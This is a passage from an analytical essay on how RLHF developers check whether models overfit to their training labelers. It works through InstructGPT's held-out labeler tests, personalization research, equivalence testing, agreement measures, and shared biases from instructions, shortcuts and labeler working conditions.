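Models trained on heavy users of a shortcut did worse than models trained on random labelers for six of the seven measures, by up to 3.5 points. For the seventh, repeating words, the difference was well within the variation between runs. Holding out random labelers lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with ignoring labelers, and accuracy was higher for two measures, so a test using only random groups could have missed how much it matters who wrote the training questions.

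What the models learned may not explain all of the difference. The labelers who used shortcuts most tended to write easier questions, so a model trained on their work faced a harder test. Malaviya and colleagues also report three runs for each random split but only one figure for each shortcut, so the smallest differences could be noise. Their labelers, like Geva and colleagues' labelers, wrote text instead of ranking it.

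Even so, OpenAI could have run a similar test on its own data. It could have grouped labelers by how often they chose the longer answer, or by how quickly they worked, then trained a reward model on labelers at one end of the scale and tested it on those at the other. A gap much larger than the 2.8 points found with random groups would have shown that the reward model depended on a habit that was common to both the training and test labelers when the groups were random.

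### Unseen users in later research

The ceiling of 72.6% to 83.6% applies only to a reward model that cannot tell people apart. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% unhappy, but if it knew each person's preference, it could in principle satisfy everyone. Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on preference models is therefore about learning individual tastes, and researchers often test the models on "unseen users", who are absent from the main training data.

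Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a reward model that gives each answer several basic scores, R₁ to R_B, instead of one. Each user i has a set of weights that add up to 1, and the user's personal score for an answer is

p_i(x, y) = w_i1·R₁(x, y) + … + w_iB·R_B(x, y).

For example, one basic score might be higher for detailed answers and another for brief ones, and a user who likes short answers would give more weight to the second. During training, the model learns the basic scores and the training users' weights together. For an unseen user, it keeps the basic scores fixed and learns only that user's weights, from a few of the user's own comparisons. Barreto and colleagues adapt their model to new people in much the same way.

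An unseen user in these personalization studies is different from a held-out labeler in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's reward models were trained on no comparisons from the held-out group before the test. *LoRe* first uses a handful of comparisons from each new user. *CoPL* (2025) tests its model on 100 unseen users, each of whom supplies 8 or 16 comparisons, depending on the dataset, before the model predicts 50 more. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) uses 30, 100 or 300 pairs per new user. High accuracy after such adaptation shows that a model can learn a new person's tastes quickly, but not that a reward model trained only on other people would have predicted that person's preferences from the start. These accuracies therefore aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 69.6%.

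Barreto and colleagues found that their adaptive model's advantage over an ordinary reward model grew as they increased the number of raters and the variety of their preferences, so the benefit of adapting indicates how much people differ. OpenAI selected its labelers with a single screening test and trained them with a single set of instructions, so they may have been less varied than the public. If so, one score for everyone would have worked better for those labelers than for other people.

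*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) isolates individual taste more directly. It predicts a user's choices with three models: one fitted to the whole population, one fitted to that user's other choices, and one fitted to a different user picked at random. The gain from personalization is the difference in accuracy between the user's own model and the random user's model. In OpenAI's test, each reward model learned from about 32 people at once, which diluted any one person's tastes, so the 2.8-point gap measures how much individual taste remained after pooling. That is the relevant measure for InstructGPT, because OpenAI pooled its labelers' choices in the same way, but the labelers could have differed from each other much more than the gap suggests.

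*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, based on criteria derived from that user's stated needs. Reward models given no information about the user chose correctly 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 97.8 to 99.1% for a model given the user's actual criteria. The models without this information still did better than chance because users' criteria overlap with things that nearly everyone values, such as a clear structure.

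A reward model can predict about 70% of the choices of someone it wasn't trained on from general ideas of quality, while missing most of what is particular to that person. This suggests that InstructGPT's 69.6% is compatible with large differences between people. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark deliberately tests personal criteria and InstructGPT's labelers were all supposed to follow the same instructions.

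An average can also hide a few people whose preferences the model predicts poorly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* recommends reporting accuracy for each user as well as the average, to reveal whether a method neglects people with minority views. Ouyang and colleagues give only the average over their held-out groups. If the reward models had predicted 36 labelers with 71% accuracy and another four with 57%, and each labeler had made the same number of comparisons, the average would still have been 69.6%.

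Like OpenAI's five-fold test, most of these later studies evaluate the reward model and not a policy trained on it. Bose and colleagues explain that this limitation is hard to avoid because a researcher with an existing dataset can set aside some of a user's past choices and try to predict them, but cannot go back and ask that user about an answer that a new policy has just written. Researchers often use another language model to judge such answers, but its judgments may be biased toward the majority's preferences.

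## What agreement rules out, and how firmly

InstructGPT did about as well with held-out labelers as with training labelers, and reward models were only 2.8 points less accurate on labelers whose data they were not trained on. How reassuring this is depends on what a gap between the groups would have measured and how large a gap the experiments could have missed.

### What a gap between the groups measures

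Suppose that a labeler's rating of an answer is a sum:

rating = intended quality + shared bias + labeler-specific preference.

For a summary, intended quality might mean accuracy and coverage. The shared bias might be a preference for a confident tone, which nearly all labelers have, and the labeler-specific preference might be a liking for "Thanks!" at the end. Real ratings are messier and the numbers below are invented, but the sum shows which of these parts can be separated by comparing two groups of labelers.

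Training on labelers' choices can raise every part of this sum. For example, the trained model might gain 0.6 over a baseline in intended quality, 0.6 from the shared bias and 0.5 from the training labelers' own preferences. These numbers are log-odds, like reward-model scores, so the function σ converts a total lead into a win rate.

| Judge | Lead over the baseline | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training labelers | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 84.6% |
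| Held-out labelers | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 76.9% |
| A judge without the shared bias | 0.6 | 64.6% |

The held-out check detects the 7.7-point drop between the first two rows. It misses the 12.3-point drop below that, because the held-out labelers like the confident tone as much as the training labelers do.

Suppose the model had learned nothing specific to its training labelers. Both groups would prefer it 76.9% of the time, and both would still overrate it by 12 points. Their win rates would be the same whether all or none of its lead of 1.2 came from quality. A gap of zero between the groups is evidence only that the model did not gain much by pleasing its training labelers in ways that don't appeal to the held-out ones.

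The example assumes that held-out labelers are indifferent to the training labelers' quirks. If they disliked those quirks, and this lowered their scores by 0.2, the win rate among them would fall to 73.1%. The gap would then be larger than the training labelers' inflation of the score, because it would also include the effect of the held-out labelers' dislike.

Whether a preference appears to be a shared bias or specific to the training labelers also depends on who the held-out labelers are. If most freelance labelers like bullet points and most nurses don't, comparing freelance training labelers with nurses will reveal that preference, but comparing them with other freelancers won't. Nurses may also have good reasons to want different things from a model, though, so disagreement with them is harder to interpret.

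A group average can almost completely hide a taste that only a few labelers have. Suppose only two of 40 training labelers like sign-offs, but so much that "Thanks!" adds 2 to the model's lead with them. They prefer the model 96% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 76.9% of the time. The training group's average is then 77.8%, about one point above the held-out group's, even though the model may now end every answer with "Thanks!" The check works best on tastes that many training labelers share and outsiders lack.

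### Why the choice of baseline matters

A win rate depends on the difference between two models, so the same quirk can produce a large gap or hardly any, depending on the opponent. Keep the trained model from the example and change only the baseline:

| Baseline | Model's lead in quality, shared bias and labeler-specific preference | Training labelers | Held-out labelers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
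| Much weaker model | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 1.0 |
| Moderately weaker model | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 7.7 |
| SFT model with most of the same quirks | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 78.6% | 76.9% | 1.7 |
| Equally good model without the quirks | 0, 0, 0.5 | 62.2% | 50.0% | 12.2 |

The quirk can change few choices in comparisons with the much weaker model. If the win rate is p, a small shift of δ in log-odds changes it by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.13 at 85% and under 0.03 at 97%. Random error also shrinks near 100%, but more slowly, so detecting the same small quirk takes nearly ten times as many comparisons at 97% as at 50%.

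In the comparison with the SFT model, most of the quirk cancels because both models share it, and the 1.7-point gap reflects only what reinforcement learning added.

In the printed results, training labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. If a labeler-specific gain of 0.5 had contributed to each rate, labelers indifferent to the quirk would have preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 77% of the time and to the SFT model about 63% of the time. Either drop would probably be visible on a chart, but a gain of 0.1 would have changed the two rates by only 1.3 and 2.0 points.

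Language-model judges have the same saturation problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models on 750 prompts by comparing each with a single baseline, and repeated this with every model as the baseline. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so with o3 as the baseline those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with one based on every possible pairing, compared with 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. Very weak baselines also did badly.

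By that standard, OpenAI chose well when it picked an SFT model from the middle of the range. But to reveal labelers' quirks, a mid-strength baseline should also be free of the training labelers' influence. Ouyang and colleagues had two models that came close, versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, which are collections of public language datasets. InstructGPT beat them 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of the time. Neither had learned from the labelers' demonstrations, although the researchers used a reward model to choose which version of each to keep. They do not report how held-out labelers compared InstructGPT with either one.

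### Other differences between the groups

If the groups differ in anything besides having supplied training data, that difference can create a gap or hide one. OpenAI screened its training labelers and not its held-out labelers, so the held-out group may have included more careless people. Suppose the model learned no quirks and attentive labelers in both groups prefer it 76.9% of the time, but held-out labelers guess on a fifth of the comparisons. Their win rate becomes

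0.8 × 76.9% + 0.2 × 50% = 71.5%.

The gap of 5.4 points would look like overfitting, though it came entirely from guessing.

A difference between the two groups can also hide overfitting completely. In the original example, the training labelers' quirks added 0.5 to the model's lead. Suppose the held-out labelers lack those quirks but are more easily impressed by a confident tone, so the shared bias adds 1.1 with them instead of 0.6. The model's lead is then 1.7 with both groups, and both prefer it 84.6% of the time. Giving the two groups different instructions can have the same effect.

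Training labelers have read thousands of answers from earlier versions of the model, and this familiarity could raise or lower their ratings of it. They may have come to see its style as normal, or they may be tired of its stock phrases and quick to notice its usual mistakes. If familiarity makes them harsher, the win rate they give the model falls toward the held-out labelers' rate, which hides some of the advantage they would otherwise give it.

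A developer can avoid most of these problems by recruiting and screening one pool of people, giving them all the same onboarding, and then choosing at random who will supply the training data. The two groups will still differ in familiarity, because only one does the training work.

A more expensive design deals with that as well. The developer splits the pool into groups A and B, trains one model on each group's data, and asks both groups to compare the two models directly. If the models are equally good and each has learned quirks worth 0.5 to its own group, group A will prefer its own model 62.2% of the time and group B will prefer group A's model 37.8% of the time. The gap is 24.5 points, twice the largest in the table above, because the models are evenly matched and each group's quirks favor a different one. Careless guessing would bring both figures closer to 50% but could not make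 each group favor its own model.

### Labelers are a sample too

A developer who holds out ten labelers wants to know about more than those ten. It wants to know how the model would do with other people like them, so the labelers are a sample, just as the prompts are. Suppose each of m labelers judges n different pairs, the average win rate is p, and the labelers' own long-run win rates have a standard deviation of τ. The variance of the measured win rate is then about

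τ²/m + [p(1 − p) − τ²]/(mn).

As in Barreto and colleagues' bound, extra comparisons from the same labelers shrink only the second term, and reducing the first takes more labelers.

Take ten held-out labelers who judge 100 pairs each, a win rate near 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points between labelers. The 95% margin of error is ±3.8 points. An analyst who treated the 1,000 judgments as independent would get ±2.2. Even ±3.8 is optimistic, because ten people give only a rough estimate of how much labelers vary. The usual correction for this, which replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution, widens the margin to ±4.4. The same 1,000 judgments can be much more or much less informative, depending on how many people make them:

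| Labelers | Pairs each | 95% margin, in points | With correction for few labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | ±6.1 | ±13.3 |
| 10 | 100 | ±3.8 | ±4.4 |
| 40 | 25 | ±2.7 | ±2.8 |
| 100 | 10 | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |

If the ten labelers judged an unlimited number of pairs, the uncorrected margin would still be ±3.1. The InstructGPT paper reports neither the number of held-out labelers nor the number of comparisons, and the missing labeler count therefore matters more.

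Some developers divide the work among many labelers. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes evaluations in which about 65 labelers judged 800 pairs. With the same 5-point spread between labelers and a win rate near 50%, accounting for that spread would raise the margin of error only from ±3.5 to ±3.7 points.

Statisticians have a standard correction for judgments that come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. It adds a term for how strongly scores in the same group move together:

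SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of scores, s_ic is score i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same formula works with labelers as the groups if there are enough labelers.

Two experiments in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) show how much difference this can make with human ratings. Both simulated a comparison between two models by resampling real ratings. One model's ratings followed the human ratings, and the other's were the same but with 30% randomly altered. One dataset contained 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all judged for safety. With 5,000 ratings, a test that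 ignored which person gave which rating found a difference in accuracy with a p-value of 0.019. Keeping track of each person across conversations raised the p-value to 0.045. In a second dataset, the same people had rated social-media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference from 500 to 2,500.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found a more extreme case in their own benchmark. Three fluent speakers of Bangla scored how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differed significantly when the researchers tested across sentences, but none did when they tested across labelers. Leaving out one labeler changed which model ranked first in two of the three possible cases, and one model ranged from first place to last.

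Much of this came from a labeler-specific preference. One labeler gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no significant preference for more emojis. Models that produced more emojis therefore tended to score higher. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 labelers, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. Their labelers barely agreed with each other, whereas InstructGPT's agreed about three-quarters of the time, so a check on InstructGPT should need fewer people. But if two or three people made most of OpenAI's held-out judgments, the similar win rates could depend heavily on who those people were.

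### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's win rate. If ten labelers from each group judge 100 pairs each under the assumptions above, the margin on the gap is about ±5.4 points. It would be about ±4.4 if the training group's result came from everyone who supplied training data, because that group would no longer be a sample of a larger team. Having both groups judge the same pairs also narrows the margin, because a pair that is easy for one group is usually easy for the other, so some of the random error cancels out.

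Suppose ten labelers from each group take part, and the win rates are 85% with training labelers and 82% with held-out labelers. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a drop of eight points, so the experiment has not shown that the groups respond alike. Fewer labelers would make the interval wider, so a developer could "pass" this check by using few labelers.

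An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual version, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out one below the margin's negative. The researcher claims equivalence only if both are ruled out. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margin and its negative.

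With a margin of 5 points, the example fails the equivalence test because its 90% interval, −1.6 to 7.6, extends past 5. The interval also includes zero, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If both groups had preferred the model exactly 85% of the time, the interval would have been ±4.5 points and the example would have narrowly passed.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the groups really are the same, the developer would need about 26 labelers in each group, again with 100 pairs each. For a margin of 3 points it would need about 72. If the only concern is that held-out labelers like the model less, the developer can test in that direction alone, which takes about 19 labelers per group instead of 26. But that test would miss a much higher win rate with held-out labelers, which would be a sign that the groups differ in some other way.

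No statistical rule sets the margin. Drug regulators conventionally count two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. RLHF has no such convention. A developer might set the margin by asking how large a drop would change its decision to release the model or reverse the model's ranking against a competitor. A margin on the log-odds scale would apply better across baselines, since a 5-point drop means more at 97% than at 60%. In *Equivalence Tests*, a standard introduction to the method, Lakens (2017) recommends fixing the margin in advance. Otherwise the developer can pick one that the result happens to satisfy.

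A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter, and OpenAI's five-fold test of reward models may be an example. Ouyang and colleagues state that their error bars are 95% confidence intervals. If that applies to the two accuracies, 72.4 ± 0.4% and 69.6 ± 0.9%, and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 2.0 to 3.6 points. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points and fail one with a margin of 3. Nobody fixed a margin beforehand, so this comparison only describes the size of the difference. The published error bars may also leave out some of the uncertainty about labelers.

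### Equal win rates can hide different judgments

Even a passed equivalence test compares only two averages. Suppose both groups prefer the new model on 80 of 100 prompts. They could have the same 20 exceptions, in which case they agree on every prompt. But the training labelers' 20 exceptions might all be requests for medical information, and the held-out labelers' might all be requests for stories. Both groups would then prefer the new model on the remaining 60 prompts and disagree about the other 40. If the groups' choices were unrelated, they would agree on

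0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the prompts. In general, two groups with the same win rate p must agree on at least |2p − 1| of the prompts. At 80% this guarantees 60% agreement, and at 50% it guarantees none.

This matters for overfitting because labelers' likes and dislikes can cancel out in the overall win rate. A model might have learned to write long answers because its training labelers liked them. If held-out labelers dislike the length on factual questions but enjoy it in stories, their overall win rate may match the training labelers' even though the two groups respond to the model differently.

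Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a way to measure agreement between two pools of labelers who judged the same items. Their measure, cross-kappa, compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

κ_x = 1 − d_o/d_e.

d_o is the share of pairs that differ when every judgment from the first pool is paired with every judgment of the same item from the second. d_e is the same share when the paired judgments can concern any items. κ_x is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the pools agree no more often than chance.

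In the example with win rates of 80%, suppose each group gives one verdict per prompt, recorded as "new model" or "baseline". Chance disagreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. With 90% agreement, κ_x is 1 − 0.10/0.32, or about 0.69. With 68% agreement it is 0, and with 60% it is −0.25. Recorded this way, κ_x measures whether the groups agree about which prompts are exceptions to the new model's usual win. If the verdicts were instead recorded as "left" or "right", with screen positions randomized, chance disagreement would be 0.5, and κ_x would also count the groups' agreement that the new model is usually better.

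A low κ_x does not by itself show that the two pools have different standards. If labelers within each pool often disagree, they will also disagree with people in the other pool. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the geometric mean of the agreement within the pools:

normalized κ_x = κ_x/√(IRR_X × IRR_Y).

Inter-rater reliability (IRR) here is Cohen's kappa, an older measure that corrects agreement within one pool for chance in the same way. Normalized κ_x is 1 when one pool perfectly reproduces the other's pattern of judgments, no matter how much individuals disagree.

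Wong and colleagues applied this to about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, which they collected from labelers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The videos, platform and form were the same in each city.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city (kappa) | κ_x | Normalized κ_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
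| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Labelers in Mexico City and Budapest saw sadness in much the same faces. They rarely agreed about awe, but people within each city rarely agreed about it either, so the normalized figure is much higher than κ_x. Contentment is the most relevant case for InstructGPT. Labelers within Mexico City agreed fairly well, as did those within Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance.

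InstructGPT's agreement rates leave the same possibility open, but they give an estimate of what good agreement between its two groups would have been. Suppose both groups had chosen between the same pairs of answers, in random order and without ties. Their within-group agreement rates of 72.6% and 77.3% would correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55, whose geometric mean is 0.50. If the groups had the same pattern of preferences, a training labeler and a held-out labeler would then have agreed about 75% of the time. An agreement rate of 65% between the groups would have meant a normalized κ_x of only about 0.6, and a substantial difference in what the groups wanted.

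Such a figure is easier to interpret if we know how consistent each group's judgments are over time. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating a labeling task at different times as well as with different people. If training labelers judged the same pairs again a month later and matched their own earlier choices no more often than held-out labelers did, inconsistency could explain the disagreement between the groups without any difference in taste.

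Normalized κ_x compares the two groups' overall patterns, so a habit of one or two people hardly affects it, and a bias that both groups share raises it. It also describes only the labelers, not the model. Two groups can have different tastes without the policy having learned either group's, so a developer would want both κ_x and the win rates.

The measure needs no extra models, but it needs more judgments of each pair. Both groups have to judge the same pairs, and at least two people in each group have to judge each pair so that the developer can calculate agreement within the group. OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of its comparisons to save money.

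## Biases from shared recruitment, instructions and working conditions

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's held-out labelers through the same vendors as its training labelers, and probably gave both groups the same instructions for the final evaluation. Both groups also did the same kind of paid work. Any of these conditions could give the two groups a shared bias. Adding more labelers under the same conditions would not reveal that bias, but changing one condition for some labelers could.

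### How an instruction can teach a model to hedge

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that InstructGPT sometimes responded that a simple question had no single answer when one answer was fairly clear. For example, they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The pumpkin would probably explode, as they point out, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the ball's size, weight and density, and only then offered some possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

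Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because of their instructions to labelers. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and labelers may have responded by rewarding hedged answers in general. This would be an easy mistake to make, because spotting a hedge is easier than judging whether it is warranted, which takes some knowledge of the subject. The reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly, and the policy would have learned to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this by training a model without the instruction, and they do not report how often InstructGPT hedged.

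Held-out labelers who read the same instruction would have the same reason to prefer a hedged answer. Suppose people normally choose a hedged answer over a direct one 40% of the time, and reading the instruction raises this to 60%. Both groups would then prefer the hedging model 60% of the time, even though most people outside the project would prefer the direct model.

We don't know whether the held-out labelers received this instruction. The excerpt OpenAI printed from its final evaluation instructions does not mention humility. Its warning against information of "questionable authenticity" might encourage hedging, but its instruction to mark down rambling answers should discourage it. If the held-out labelers worked only from instructions like these, they may have disliked the hedging more than the training labelers did.

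Even then, the overall win rate might have barely moved, because open-ended factual questions made up 12.4% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data. If the test prompts had a similar share, and hedging lowered InstructGPT's win rate on those questions by 20 points, its overall win rate would have fallen by only 2.5 points.

A developer could measure the effect of the line about humility by randomly splitting one pool of new labelers in half and including the line in only one half's instructions. Both halves would compare the same pairs of answers, so any difference in their preferences beyond chance would come from that line. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions and interface designs affect labelers' choices and, through them, the model.

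They also believe that adversarial data collection, in which people search for prompts that make the model fail, could greatly reduce the hedging. But labelers would still have to judge the answers to those prompts, and if they followed the same instruction, the new data could reinforce the hedging instead.

### WebGPT's new contractors

In an evaluation the year before the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI did change the instructions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one a reward model scored highest.

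The researchers had given their labelers detailed criteria, which stressed that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. They worried that ordinary users might not share these criteria, so for one of their two evaluations they hired new contractors who had never seen the criteria, and gave these contractors only minimal instructions. They also removed WebGPT's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any and labelers could have used them to identify the model's answers.

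| | Usual procedure | New contractors |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's opponent | People using the same web browser as the model | The top-voted Reddit answer |
| Instructions | Detailed | Minimal |
| Citations | Shown | Removed |
| WebGPT's win rate | 56% | 69% |

The outsiders compared WebGPT with Reddit answers, while the labelers who followed the usual procedure compared it with human demonstrators' answers, so the 69% doesn't establish that the outsiders liked WebGPT more. In log-odds, WebGPT led the demonstrators by 0.24 and the Reddit answers by 0.80. The difference could come from weaker competing answers, different judges or both.

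If the usual procedure had put the Reddit answers 1.0 below the demonstrators' answers, WebGPT would have beaten Reddit 78% of the time, and the new contractors' 69% would be a drop of nearly nine points. If it had put the Reddit answers only 0.2 below, WebGPT would have won 61% of the time, and 69% would be a rise of eight points. The published numbers are consistent with both cases.

Nakano and colleagues trusted the comparison with the demonstrators more. References help labelers check facts, and detailed criteria make it clearer why they chose an answer. WebGPT and the demonstrators also wrote in similar styles, which made it harder to tell them apart. The Reddit answers were also at a disadvantage because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies, and some replies relied on links that OpenAI had told the contractors not to follow.

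These are good reasons when measuring how well WebGPT meets OpenAI's criteria, but they matter less when testing whether the criteria themselves are biased, because everyone who applies them will repeat the bias. The new contractors' verdict is more useful for that test, even though nobody knows exactly what they were looking for. It shows that WebGPT's answers could appeal to people who had not read the criteria and could not see the citations.

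Removing the citations also removed another possible source of shared bias. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing references that labelers find convincing, even if those references do not represent the evidence fairly. Such references can mislead new labelers as easily as training labelers. Hiding the references prevents this but also takes away the easiest way to check the answer.

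OpenAI could have separated the effects by still comparing the model's answers with the Reddit answers, but randomly assigning new contractors to detailed or minimal instructions. The difference between these two groups would measure the effect of the instructions. The difference between the group with detailed instructions and the training labelers would measure the effect of using new people. Giving the training labelers minimal instructions would work less well, because they could hardly forget criteria they had applied for months.

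### Copying as a quick check for accuracy

Working conditions can create a shared bias if they encourage everyone to take the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this when they looked at what their summarization models had learned. Their main model had learned from 60,000 labels, and it mostly copied whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize. Labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers compared both with a simple alternative that copies the first three sentences of the text:

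| | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Model's win rate against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences' win rate against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Model's win rate against the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Model's summaries that the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

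Labelers preferred copying to bad paraphrasing partly because they were following their instructions. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. A copied sentence is usually true, while a supervised model that paraphrased more was accurate on only 8 of 30 Reddit posts and 19 of 30 news articles.

This does not explain why the labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries by human writers. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labelers were evaluating something other than the quality the researchers intended. They suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, which is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful.

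The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers report no record of how the labelers worked. The researchers cut long texts to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may also have contributed. If labelers saw only the shortened version, a human-written summary of the whole article could mention facts missing from that version, and labelers were instructed to penalize such facts.

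The way the researchers combined judgments made any shared preference look stronger. Three labelers judged each article, and the majority decided. If each labeler independently prefers the copied summary with probability p, the majority prefers it with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If each of three labelers independently prefers the model's output with probability 75%, the majority prefers it 84% of the time, which matches the model's win rate on news articles. A majority vote helps when one labeler has unusual taste or is briefly careless, because the other two can outvote that person. But when all three use the same shortcut, the vote makes their preference look stronger than it is.

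The researchers were collecting labels while the model was training, so the labeling company, Scale AI, changed its usual quality controls to return answers quickly. It first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected examples on which they agreed. It then mixed these examples into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted labelers had favored copying, this process would have kept freelancers who did the same and might have removed some who read more carefully. It could have passed the shortcut on to each new group of labelers.

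Ziegler and colleagues did not test their models with a separate group, so we can only infer that new labelers would have favored copying too. This is plausible because the shortcut saves anyone time and requires no experience with the model. But new labelers with more time, or different quality checks, might have read the summaries properly.

The shortcut may also have been specific to summarization. The same researchers had labelers choose the happiest of four continuations of a story. On this task, a researcher and a labeler agreed 44 ± 5% of the time, and two labelers agreed 38 ± 2% of the time. On Reddit summaries, labelers had agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which hinted that they shared a standard of their own, but the story results give no sign of this.

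Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of only picking the best one. This could expose shortcuts of this kind, because a labeler who had only checked for copying would struggle to explain what the summary left out. Developers could also plant test pairs, each containing a faithful paraphrase and a copied sentence that misses the point. These would reveal the shortcut even if both groups used it, because the developers would already know which summary was better.

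### Strain on labelers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labelers' emotional state could also create a shared bias. They suggest that labelers who work under lasting stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, might start to prefer answers that validate their feelings immediately and leave advice for later. Labelers who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts might all shift in the same direction.

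They model this with a simple average. Let p₀ be the share of labelers who would normally prefer an answer, f the fraction of judgments that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the preference. The share who prefer the answer in the training data is then

p₀ + fδ.

If 20% of judgments come from people under strain, and strain raises the preference by 15 points, the average rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce this increase.

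Judgments may also cluster by workplace. If N labelers work in clusters of n, and ρ is the correlation between judgments within a cluster, they are worth about

N/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent labelers. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labelers are worth about 48. The correlation leaves the 3-point shift unchanged, but makes it harder to measure.

A shift from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the difference between two answers' reward-model scores, but reinforcement learning can magnify this. If a policy perfectly maximized the score minus the penalty for drifting, its odds of writing one answer instead of the other would grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β), or about 400 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. Real training stops far short of this ideal, so the actual effect would be much smaller.

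All of this is a hypothesis, and the numbers for f, δ and ρ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that they have no direct evidence of such a change in RLHF labelers, and that nobody has directly measured ρ for these labelers. The evidence they cite comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers have described violent material, high daily quotas and little mental health support. Some of these workers may also compare model outputs for the same vendors, but public records don't show how many. They also acknowledge other explanations for emotionally warm models, such as companies making them warm on purpose.

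InstructGPT's labelers showed little sign of strain in a voluntary, anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. All 19 respondents were glad to have done the task and 17 thought the pay was fair, though 6 found the work repetitive. This is weak evidence because unhappy labelers may not have replied, and the researchers do not say whether any respondents were held-out labelers.

Whether a held-out check could detect strain among labelers depends on the source of the strain. If it builds up over months of labeling for one project, people who join for the final evaluation will not have it yet, so their preferences may differ from the training labelers'. If it comes from conditions throughout a vendor's workforce, such as low pay or other distressing assignments, the new labelers will have it too.

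Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for validating answers should grow with a labeler's exposure to upsetting content, but only companies with detailed records of their labelers can test this. A company could also randomly assign half of a group of labelers to a shift without upsetting content, and show everyone in the group some of the same pairs at the start and end of the shift. If the other half's choices changed more, that would be evidence that the content affects them.

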